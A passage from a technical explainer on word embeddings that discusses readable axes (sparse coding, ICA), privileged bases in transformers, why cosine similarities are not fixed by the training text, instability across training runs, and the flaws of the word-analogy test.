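### Sparse coding

Sparse coding gives up the requirement that there be only as many axes as dimensions. Brian Murphy and colleagues used a non-negative form of it in 2012 to build word vectors with readable coordinates. Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to ready-made embeddings, typically turning 300 coordinates into 3,000, of which more than 90% were zero. For each word vector xᵢ, their program looks for a list of coordinates aᵢ, and for the whole vocabulary it looks for a shared set of directions, the columns of a matrix D, that minimise

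Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − D aᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖²

The first term measures how badly the chosen directions reconstruct the original vector. In the second, ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. This penalty makes many coordinates exactly zero, because a small coordinate that hardly improves the reconstruction would increase the second term more than it reduces the first. The last term prevents the program from reducing the penalty by making the directions very long and the coordinates very small.

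In the non-negative version, coordinates can't fall below zero, so each word is a sum of features it has, and no feature can cancel another. This constraint may do little harm to SGNS embeddings. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson flipped the axes of a 50-dimensional model so that each had a positive average, then replaced the remaining negative values with zero. The correlation with SimLex-999 fell only from 0.283 to 0.276.

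In a word intrusion test, judges picked out the word that didn't belong 71% of the time on Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coordinates, up from 57% on the original dense ones. In Park and colleagues' automatic test, however, where a higher ratio indicates more interpretable coordinates, sparse coding lowered the ratio for SGNS from 1.258 to 1.089. The human test measures readability more directly, but it covered only 25 high-variance coordinates from each model.

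In a 300-dimensional space, 3,000 directions are too many to be a basis, so each vector has many possible lists of coordinates, and the penalty determines which one the program returns. The method also changes the cosines between words. Their correlation with SimLex-999 fell from 0.436 to 0.417 for Faruqui and colleagues' skip-gram vectors and rose from 0.369 to 0.389 for GloVe.

### Independent components

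Independent component analysis (ICA) was developed to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people talking at once in a recording. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied it to embeddings in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean vector from every embedding.
2. Whiten the embeddings: rotate them to their principal components and rescale each component to a variance of 1.
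3. Rotate the whitened embeddings so that the values on each axis are as far from a normal distribution as possible.

After whitening, the variance is the same in every direction, so it can't help to choose the final axes. The last step instead relies on a mixture of independent quantities being closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves. Kurtosis is one measure of this. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when most values are close to the mean and a few are extreme. If two independent coordinates of equal variance both have a kurtosis of 9, an axis halfway between them has a kurtosis of 6. A program that searches for high kurtosis will therefore move back towards the original two axes.

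An axis is also easy to interpret when most words score near zero on it and a few score very high. In an SGNS model, the top words on one ICA axis included *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*, and those on another included *cars*, *car* and *ferrari*. *Ferrari* also scored high on an axis for Italian words. The distance ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax (one of the rotations Park and colleagues used) and 1.13 for principal components.

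People find the ICA axes more readable too. Musil and Mareček's judges found 42% of the intruders on the ICA axes, against 31% on the raw coordinates. Most ICA axes have a theme at only one end, so even judges who always found the intruder at that end and guessed at the other would find only 60%. GPT-4 found 51% on the ICA axes and 27% on the raw ones.

### Adding up a cosine axis by axis

In any basis with perpendicular axes of unit length, a cosine is a sum with one term per axis. If x̂ and ŷ are the two vectors scaled to length one,

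cos(x, y) = x̂₁ŷ₁ + x̂₂ŷ₂ + … + x̂ₙŷₙ

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses this to explain individual similarity scores. In GloVe vectors after ICA, *ultraviolet* and *light* have a cosine of 0.485. On an axis whose top words concern the spectrum, *ultraviolet* has a value of 0.535 and *light* has 0.554. The product of these values, 0.296, is 61% of the cosine. A chemistry axis adds 0.030, and most other axes add almost nothing. *Ultraviolet* and *spacecraft* have a cosine of 0.260, of which 0.155 comes from a space axis.

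Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the terms with chance to decide which are worth interpreting. In 300 dimensions, a coordinate of a random unit vector has a standard deviation of 0.058, the same as the cosine of two random vectors. The product of two such coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/300. After a correction for testing 300 axes at once, the spectrum and chemistry axes were significant for the pair. For *light* alone, a boxing axis was also significant, presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight.

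Rotating the axes leaves the cosine unchanged but changes how much each coordinate contributes to it. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), the cosine of 0.6 is 0.3 + 0.3 on the original axes and −0.2 + 0.8 after a 45° rotation. Similarly, the whitened GloVe vectors for *ultraviolet* and *light* have a cosine of 0.485 on both the ICA axes and the principal components, but on the principal components it is the sum of many small terms, none of which stands out. The claim that the two words are similar because of the spectrum is therefore only as well supported as the choice of the ICA axes. It also applies to the whitened vectors, whose cosines differ from those of the original embedding because whitening rescales the axes.

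### Are readable axes discovered or imposed?

Some methods explicitly impose their own axes. *Word Equations* (2020) writes each embedding as a combination of other words and grammatical features. Its equation for *carbon* begins with 0.79 × *nitrogen*, minus 0.38 × a feature for capital letters, plus 0.3 × *fossil*. The equation is readable because a person chose readable words and features, so its readability is no evidence that the embedding is organised along those axes.

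The case for discovery is stronger with ICA, because it uses no list of concepts. If its axes reflect structure in the data, ICA should find them again when someone rotates the embedding first, reruns the program or trains on another language. In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings of seven languages from fastText, a relative of word2vec that also builds vectors from parts of words. They used translated word pairs only afterwards, to match the axes. Many axes had clear counterparts across languages, including those for first names, ships, plants and meals. The principal components matched much less well.

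They then used the matched axes to test whether an English word's vector was closest to that of its correct translation in five European languages. Accuracy was 19% on one collection of embeddings and 43% on another, compared with 1% and 2% for principal components. A map fitted directly to word pairs reached 85% and 79%, so the shared axes capture only part of what the languages have in common. The ICA results hardly changed when the researchers randomly rotated and stretched each embedding beforehand, so the axes can't have come from the coordinates in the original files.

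Contextual embeddings have similar axes. ICA on BERT vectors for 100,000 word occurrences gave many axes that matched those of English fastText. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2024) found over 100 axes that GloVe shared with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia.

Some ICA axes are less dependable. The program starts from random values and always returns as many axes as the user requests, even if some contain only noise. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran it ten times on 300-dimensional fastText vectors and grouped the axes that recurred. By their measure, 118 groups were reliable for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese. Only 26 groups were common to all three languages, with themes such as war, film and mathematics. Five people fluent in the three languages judged whether matched axes were similar enough. They agreed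 with each other in 70% of comparisons, compared with 53% expected by chance.

Even a stable axis may reflect the training texts more than meaning in general. In a model trained mostly on news, Musil and Mareček found one axis for basketball scores and another for the surnames of famous people called David. The axes also aren't fully independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence that remains after ICA and found that strongly dependent axes tend to have related meanings. Perhaps a third of the English axes are repeatable features of the embedding, and you can't tell which ones from a single run.

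### Why transformers have special coordinates

A transformer passes each token's vector through a series of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and contextual embeddings usually come from it.

Inside a layer, some coordinates are special by design. Many networks apply a function to each coordinate separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. That replacement leaves (1, 3) unchanged but turns its rotated version, (−1.41, 2.83), into (0, 2.83). Rotating before applying the function gives a different result from rotating afterwards, so the network's behaviour depends on the axes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

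The residual stream should have no privileged basis, because the layers read from it and write to it through matrices. If we rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to match, the model computes the same function. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why real models still have a few coordinates with extremely large values, the rogue dimensions that distort cosines. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would be spread over many coordinates, and the values in one token's vector would have a kurtosis of about 3. In a 200-million-parameter model the kurtosis was far higher, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

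Elhage and colleagues then ruled out the model's normalisation step, which depends slightly on the axes, as the cause of the extreme values. The values remained when they replaced that step with a version that doesn't depend on the axes. They also ruled out rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, because rotating a finished model barely changed its performance. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. These performed as well as the normal model, so transformers don't need a privileged basis in the stream to work.

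The remaining candidate was Adam, which adjusts the model's parameters during training. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. On the first step, this makes all the steps equal in size, so a gradient of (3, 1) leads to a step in the direction (1, 1). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is now the direction of the original first axis. The path of training therefore depends on the axes, even when rotating them leaves the loss unchanged.

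Elhage and colleagues treated Adam as the likely cause but hadn't tested this directly. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested it on a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories. The privileged basis disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. Static embeddings could be affected too, since the original GloVe software uses AdaGrad, an older method that also scales each parameter's steps separately.

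A privileged basis allows a single coordinate to represent a single concept, but doesn't guarantee it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that single neurons, the coordinates inside layers, often respond to several unrelated things, and says there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with coordinates of the residual stream. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a growing consensus that single neurons have some tendency to represent single concepts, but says the question is far from settled.

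### Two-dimensional maps

A plot of an embedding also depends on a choice of axes, and it discards nearly all of them. In a plot of the first two principal components, the distance between two words can be smaller than the true distance but never larger, because leaving out coordinates only removes terms from the sum of squares. Words that are far apart in the plot are therefore far apart in the embedding. The plot also keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. The share of variance it leaves out is easy to report. If 300 components had equal variance, the first two would account for less than 1% of the total.

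Angles in a two-dimensional plot can differ from the angles between the full vectors. For example, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but a plot of their first two coordinates shows them at a right angle. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the mean first, so the centre of the plot isn't the origin used for cosine similarity.

Many published word maps use t-SNE instead, a method that tries to keep neighbours together rather than to preserve distances. It first converts the distances between words into probabilities pᵢⱼ that are high for close neighbours and almost zero for all other pairs. It does the same for the points on the map, with a different formula, to get probabilities qᵢⱼ. Then it moves the points around to minimise

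Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Close neighbours that end up far apart on the map add a lot to this sum, but distant words add very little wherever they land, so the gaps between clusters are unreliable. The sizes of clusters are unreliable too, because t-SNE adjusts the distance it treats as close to the density around each word, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally large. The map's axes have no meaning, because the sum depends only on distances, which stay the same when the map is rotated.

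Mimno and Thompson plotted the word vectors and context vectors of one SGNS model using both principal components and t-SNE. The principal-component plot was crowded, but it showed that the two sets of vectors lie in different regions. The t-SNE map was much easier to read but did not show this separation.

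## Does the training text determine the angles between words?

The training text only partly determines the angles between words. Many sets of word vectors with different angles between them can give the same dot products with their context vectors, and therefore the same SGNS or GloVe loss. The training procedure narrows the choice among these sets, but for reasons that have little to do with meaning. The angles also depend on which documents are in the training text, and in a small collection a different sample can replace all of a word's nearest neighbours.

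### Same loss, different angles

Unlike rotations, some changes to the vectors leave the loss the same but alter the cosines. Let M be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes its effect. If we multiply every word vector by M and every context vector by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, then

(Mw) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀc) = wᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀc = wᵀ(M⁻¹M)ᵀc = w · c

SGNS therefore gives every word pair the same probability as before, and GloVe fits its table of counts equally well. The cosine between two word vectors, however, can take almost any value:

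| | Original | Word vectors' second axis shrunk tenfold | Word vectors' second axis stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 10) |
| Second word | (1, −1) | (1, −0.1) | (1, −10) |
| Context vector | (2, 3) | (2, 30) | (2, 0.3) |
| Products with the context vector | 5 and −1 | 5 and −1 | 5 and −1 |
| Cosine of the two words | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |

By cosine, the two words look unrelated in the first version, nearly identical in the second and almost opposite in the third. Yet all three versions give the same predictions about the text. Even just halving the second axis raises the cosine from 0 to 0.6.

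A matrix M that transforms K-dimensional word vectors has K² free numbers, and *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) shows that none of them affects how well SGNS fits the text. Some of these numbers only rotate the space or scale it evenly, which leaves cosines unchanged. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) counts K(K + 1)/2 − 1 that do change cosines, or 45,149 in 300 dimensions. In that case, M can put any 300 words at right angles to one another if their vectors are linearly independent, but it cannot do this for a whole vocabulary. Two vectors that point in exactly the same direction will still do so whichever M is used.

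Adding each word's two vectors together, as in GloVe, doesn't remove the ambiguity, because M changes the two in different ways.

Carrington and colleagues tested how much the choice among embeddings with equal loss matters by transforming ready-made 300-dimensional vectors. They applied 1,000 random stretches to GloVe's axes and compared the cosines with human ratings each time. The correlations varied widely, and the original embedding scored near the top of the range, higher than most of the stretched versions. They then searched for the stretch with the highest score, which raised the correlation with SimLex-999 from 0.371 to 0.560 for GloVe and from 0.441 to 0.583 for word2vec. These gains are too optimistic, as the paper acknowledges, because the search adjusted 300 numbers on the same word pairs used for scoring. But they show how differently two embeddings with equal loss can score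 on a standard test.

### The argument from recommender systems

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) is the best-known warning about this problem and comes from research on recommender systems. It studies linear models, whose best solutions have exact formulas. The data are a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per item. The rows of B are the item embeddings, and a user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has consumed.

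They compared two training objectives, in which ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because D and D⁻¹ cancel. This replacement also rescales the axes of the item embeddings by arbitrary amounts, which changes the cosines between them.

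The most striking case arises when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a table as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much each pair of columns contributes to the table. For the first objective, the best product is

ABᵀ = V S Vᵀ

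where S is diagonal with entries 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²), and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of X. The objective doesn't determine how to divide S between A and B. If all of it goes into A, then B = V. The rows of V are also perpendicular unit vectors in this case, so every item has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with every other item, whatever the users consumed. Steck and colleagues call this "quite a bizarre result". If all of S goes into B instead, the item cosines are very different, but the model recommends exactly the same items.

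The second objective avoids this problem by penalising the user and item embeddings separately, so stretching one and shrinking the other changes the penalty. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines, so its cosines are unique. According to the paper, it is an open question whether these cosines are the best ones for measuring similarity. In earlier experiments, the first objective predicted users' choices better on data held out from training, which is a reason to prefer it.

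To illustrate the problem in embeddings with fewer dimensions, they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in 5 clusters. Each user preferred some clusters to others, and items differed in popularity. They trained 50-dimensional embeddings and checked whether the cosines between items recovered the clusters. Three moderate choices of D for the first objective, and the unique solution of the second, gave four very different patterns of similarity. They compared the patterns visually, without a numerical score, so the results show that the choice matters but not how much.

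One of their remedies is to compare items or users by the model's predictions instead of by their embeddings. For words, this would mean listing each word's dot products with all the context vectors and comparing the lists. If we add a second context vector, (1, 0), to the example above, the two words' lists are (5, 1) and (−1, 1). The cosine between these lists is −0.55 in all three versions of the example. However, each list is as long as the vocabulary, and someone must still decide how much weight to give each context word.

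The paper doesn't test word embeddings. Its authors expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where several kinds of penalty act on different layers, but they don't test this either.

### How training picks a solution

For word embeddings, the training procedure makes a choice that the loss leaves open. When SGNS adjusts a word vector w and a context vector c, it adds gc to w and gw to c, where g is the same small number for both. Now take any two coordinates i and j, and compare two sums:

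Σ wᵢwⱼ over all word vectors, and Σ cᵢcⱼ over all context vectors

The step changes both sums by the same amount, g(wᵢcⱼ + cᵢwⱼ), apart from a much smaller term in g². The difference between the sums therefore stays close to its starting value, which is nearly zero because the vectors start out very short. So training that begins with short vectors and takes small steps ends with word and context vectors whose sums roughly match.

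If the sums matched exactly and the vectors used all the dimensions, the vectors could vary only by rotation and reflection, which don't change cosines, so the cosines would be unique. Stretching the word vectors' second axis tenfold would break the match, because it multiplies one sum of squares by 100 and divides the other by 100. In practice the match is only approximate, because real training steps aren't infinitely small and GloVe's software scales the steps for each parameter separately.

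A penalty on the squares of all the coordinates has a similar effect. In the example with one context vector, these squares add up to 17 in the original, 906 in the shrunken version and 206 in the stretched one, so the penalty is smallest for the original. Standard SGNS has no such penalty, but Yrjänäinen and colleagues discuss an earlier proof that adding one leaves rotation as the only freedom in choosing the vectors.

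One proposal is to remove the rotations too, by holding K of the context vectors at fixed values during training. Each coordinate then has a single best value, so it makes sense to calculate its uncertainty. But the fixed values can be any K linearly independent vectors, and different choices give different cosines, so the training text still doesn't determine the angles between words.

The final layer of a language model has the same kind of freedom, since it scores next tokens by dot products between contextual embeddings and output vectors. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates a theorem that if two such models make identical predictions and their vectors are varied enough, their embeddings are related by a linear transformation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this transformation preserves angles. Still, according to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying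 Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), gradient descent often pushes a language model towards a space where ordinary angles reflect meaning.

### Weighting the singular values

Count-based embeddings make the choice explicit. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they occurred independently:

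PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the SGNS loss is lowest when w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k, where k is the number of random words per real neighbour. So the text determines, at best, a table of these dot products, which SGNS factors into word vectors and context vectors.

The singular value decomposition can factor a similar table directly. In practice, programs first replace the table's negative entries with zero. If the table is approximately UΣVᵀ, the word vectors can be the rows of UΣᵖ for any exponent p, because their products with the context vectors, the rows of VΣ¹⁻ᵖ, are the same for every p. Suppose two words have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) in U, up to a common factor, and the singular values are 4 and 1. The cosine between their word vectors is 0 for p = 0, 0.6 for p = 0.5 and 0.88 for p = 1.

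The traditional choice was p = 1, for which the dot products between word vectors equal those between rows of the compressed table. Levy and colleagues compared it with the other two, using 500-dimensional vectors from the English Wikipedia. These are the average correlations with human ratings on six sets of word pairs:

| Words on either side | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.611 | 0.551 |
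| 5 | 0.616 | 0.612 | 0.534 |
| 10 | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.484 |

The traditional choice did worst for every window size, though it has the clearest theoretical justification. Levy and colleagues note that p = 0.5 treats word and context vectors symmetrically, as SGNS does, but say it isn't clear in theory why this should work better.

The singular values may not be special. On WordSim-353, Carrington and colleagues replaced them with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or with random numbers, varied the exponent in the same way, and got results that were about as good. A researcher who tunes the exponent searches along one line through a space of solutions with thousands of dimensions.

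### Training on the cosine itself

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies to Steck and colleagues. Bouhsine accepts their mathematics but attributes the problem to training on dot products and then measuring with cosines. He proposes keeping every embedding at length one during training. Models that do this include CLIP, which matches images with captions, and sentence-transformers, a family of models that embed whole sentences. Scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because the cosine doesn't depend on their lengths.

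Bouhsine's proof that this removes the freedom completely doesn't account for stretches whose effects on a vector's length cancel. Scaled to length one, the two words in the example are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first axis by 1.2 and the second by about 0.75 keeps both lengths at one but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.44. But each additional word adds a condition that a stretch must satisfy. In 300 dimensions, a vocabulary of more than about 45,000 words would normally rule out everything except rotations and reflections. Training on unit vectors therefore removes much of the freedom, and often all of it.

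This answers the objection that the cosines are arbitrary, but only for models trained in this way. SGNS and GloVe are not among them.

### Training again from a different random start

Two runs of word2vec on the same text give different cosines because each run starts from different vectors and draws different random words. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured this effect in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* by counting how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two embeddings share. They trained word2vec three times on about 28,000 sentences from the arts pages of the *New York Times*. On average, any two of the three lists for *international* had four words in common. *Metropolitan* and *national* appeared in all three lists, while *chairwoman* and *glimmerglass* each appeared in only one.

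They then compared 2,521 words across embeddings that could also differ in training text, algorithm and number of dimensions. Average overlap was 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns and 22% for punctuation marks. When both embeddings came from the same kind of text, GloVe was the most stable algorithm and word2vec was considerably less stable.

Overlap is a strict measure because, when many words are almost tied, a tiny change in cosine can push the tenth neighbour out of the list. Instability also matters less if a program keeps adjusting the vectors. Wendlandt and colleagues used word2vec vectors in a program that labels parts of speech, and found that training the program generally moved the vectors of unstable words further than those of stable words. The program labelled 95.5% of words correctly when it could adjust the vectors and 85.0% when it couldn't.

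### Training on a different sample of documents

Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, separated the effect of random starts from that of the documents. They used six collections: two sections of the *New York Times*, two Reddit forums and the opinions of two US appeals courts. For each collection and each of four algorithms, they trained 50 models in each of three ways:

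- on the same documents in the same order
- on the same documents in random order
- on a bootstrap sample, which draws as many documents as the collection contains but returns each one before the next draw, so that some appear repeatedly and about 37% not at all

They then measured how much the cosines of 20 query words varied across the 50 models. Shuffling the documents added little to the variation between runs on identical text. Bootstrap sampling increased the variation for all four algorithms. The increase was slight for compressed PMI tables, which already varied between runs because the program randomly dropped occurrences of common words.

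GloVe's cosines were among the most stable when training was repeated on identical text. If training reached solutions with equal loss at random, the cosines would differ greatly from one random start to the next. This suggests that GloVe's training reaches similar solutions each time, though they aren't necessarily the best ones for measuring similarity.

Antoniak and Mimno trained SGNS on bootstrap samples of one court's 9,729 opinions, and the nearest neighbours of *pregnancy* changed almost completely from one sample to the next. The closest words were *viability*, *pregnancies* and *abortion* in one run, *trimester*, *surgery* and *incarceration* in another, and *abdomen*, *tenure* and *stepfather* in a third. Of the seven top-ten lists they report, the first and last had no words in common. A legal scholar who trained only one model could draw a conclusion about how judges think of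 pregnancy that would be contradicted by the results of another run.

Even a large collection can give unstable cosines. The court opinions contain about 20 million words and the posts from a Reddit science forum about 15 million, but the forum's words are spread over 331,635 documents. In seven GloVe runs on the forum, the nearest neighbour of *evolution* was always *selection*, and most changes to the rest of the neighbour list were in its order. The two examples use different algorithms, so document length can't explain the whole contrast. But the cosines varied less when Antoniak and Mimno drew single sentences instead of whole documents. A defendant's name may occur dozens of times in one opinion and nowhere else, so leaving out that opinion removes the name entirely.

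They recommend averaging cosines over bootstrap samples, and found that about 20 samples are enough. The average still depends on how the algorithm chooses among solutions with equal loss, because that choice affects the model trained on each sample in the same way.

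## When does the difference between two word vectors stand for a relation?

The difference between two word vectors stands for a relation if other pairs of words with the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, the vector that leads from *man* to *woman* should also lead roughly from *king* to *queen*. This tends to happen when the words in each pair differ in the same way in which words appear near them in text, as masculine and feminine nouns differ in how often they appear near *he* and *she*. The standard test overstates how consistent these differences are.

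### The parallelogram and the standard test

If woman − man = queen − king, the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, and

king − man + woman = queen

The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson used parallelograms as a model of analogy in 1973. In a real embedding the sum almost never lands exactly on a word, so a program looks for the word closest to it. To answer "a is to a* as b is to what?", it returns the word x with the highest value of

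cos(x, a* − a + b)

Researchers call the difference a* − a the offset, and b* usually stands for the correct answer.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the test that most later work uses. It has 8,869 semantic questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as "*great* is to *greater* as *tough* is to what?" Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations and combined the pairs into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. Only the exact word counts as correct, so synonyms count as mistakes.

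Their best skip-gram model, with 1,000 dimensions and 6 billion words of news text, correctly answered 66% of the semantic questions and 65% of the syntactic ones. Mikolov and colleagues later reached 61% overall with a 300-dimensional SGNS model trained on a billion words. Random guessing would almost never succeed with vocabularies of this size. One model wrongly matched *France* with *tapas* when given *Japan* and *sushi*, and *uranium* with *plutonium* when given *copper* and *Cu*. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

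Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix M can change their cosines, but it preserves an exact parallelogram, because Ma* − Ma + Mb equals M(a* − a + b). The analogy test uses the cosine to pick the closest word, so its answer can still change when the parallelogram is only approximate.

### The rule against input words

The program skips a, a* and b when it searches for the closest word. Mikolov and colleagues mention this rule only in brackets. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot suspect in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) that many specialists don't know about it.

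The rule does much of the work. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed it for SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia and web pages. The closest word was then b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, which leaves at most 2% for correct answers. In other words, the word closest to king − man + woman is usually *king*. With a well-known set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News, Nissim and colleagues found a smaller but still large drop, from 74% to 21%. They also tried a formula by Levy and Goldberg that multiplies and divides cosines instead of adding and subtracting them:

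cos(x, a*) cos(x, b) / cos(x, a)

Its accuracy fell from 75% to 47%.

A short calculation for vectors of length one shows how consistent the offsets must be to succeed without the rule. Let r = a* − a be the offset of the example pair and s = b* − b that of the pair in question. The correct answer b* scores higher than b only if

r · s > ½ ‖s‖²

If the two offsets have the same length, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. The frequent failures suggest that the angle between offsets for the same relation is often larger. The offsets may still be related, because in 300 dimensions even a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance.

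The rule also affected a debate about stereotypes. With the Google News vectors, the program completes "he is to doctor as she is to" with *nurse*, but only because the rule excludes *doctor*. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words, the result was *doctor*, and the result for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*. They argue that analogies are a poor way to measure bias in embeddings, though they cite other evidence that the bias exists. People also choose which answers to report. When Nissim and colleagues reran a set of published analogies, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average among the closest words.

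The rule that excludes input words makes some analogy questions impossible to answer correctly, because sometimes an input word is the right answer. For example, the past tense of *split* is *split*, and *cat* is to *animal* as *dog* is to *animal*.

### Correct answers without a consistent offset

Even with the rule in place, a program can answer correctly when the two offsets have nothing in common. Suppose *debug* is (0, 5, 0) and *debugging* is (0, 5, 1), so the offset is (0, 0, 1). If *scream* is (5, 0, 0) and *screaming* is (5, 1, 0), their offset is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the first.

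| Candidate | Cosine with *scream* plus the offset | Cosine with *scream* minus the offset | Cosine with *scream* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *scream* (5, 0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| *screaming* (5, 1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| *yell* (4, 3, 0) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The rule removes *scream* from the candidates, and the program returns *screaming*. It would return the same word if it subtracted the offset or ignored it, because the offset is short compared with the vector for *scream*. Adding the offset hardly moves the starting point, so the answer is the nearest neighbour of *scream*.

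Linzen measured how often this happens by comparing the usual method with two simpler ones. One returns the word closest to b and ignores the example pair altogether. The other returns the word closest to a* + b and ignores only a. These are the average accuracies over the 14 relations for three SGNS models:

| Words on either side in training | Usual method | Closest to a* + b | Closest to b |
|---|---|---|---|
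| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The offset clearly contributes something, but less than the raw scores suggest. The model with the narrowest window has the lowest score but provides the most evidence for consistent offsets, because the simpler methods account for so little of its success.

The averages hide large differences between relations. In the five-word model, the nearest neighbour of a singular noun was its plural 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mainly shows that singular and plural nouns are close together.

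Reversing the questions also tests whether a relation is a consistent offset. If *debug* to *debugging* is a consistent offset, then *debugging* to *debug* is the same offset with its sign changed, and both directions should be equally easy. But when Linzen reversed the pairs, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. Across relations, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in how often b* was the nearest neighbour of b.

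Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that two methods that outperform the offset also depend on how similar the words' vectors are. They argue against using word-vector analogies as a benchmark or as a model of how words are related.

### From ratios of probabilities to parallelograms

Although the test overstates the case, offsets do work better than the simpler methods, and neither SGNS nor GloVe trains on analogies. The usual explanation starts from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities, like those that motivated GloVe. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, sets out a version that Levy and Goldberg proposed in 2014. For most neighbouring words χ,

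p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman) ≈ p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen)

where p(χ | man) is the probability of finding χ near *man*. For words such as *sleep*, *the* and *food*, both ratios are close to 1. For *he*, both are well above 1, and for *she* and *dress*, well below.

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences. Subtracting log p(χ) from every term then changes nothing overall, and since PMI(w, χ) = log p(χ | w) − log p(χ), the condition becomes

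PMI(man, χ) − PMI(woman, χ) ≈ PMI(king, χ) − PMI(queen, χ)

If each word's vector is its row in the PMI table, with one coordinate per neighbouring word, the two offsets agree in every coordinate, and the four words form a parallelogram, exactly when the ratios are equal for every χ. There are likely to be exceptions. *Elizabeth*, for instance, is probably much more common near *queen* than near *king*, but not by the same ratio near *woman* as compared with *man*.

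This argument applies to vectors that have one entry for each word in the vocabulary. Compressing the table with a singular value decomposition preserves an exact parallelogram, because each compressed vector is a linear function of the word's row. But parallelograms in real data are approximate, so a theory also needs to explain how compression affects the errors.

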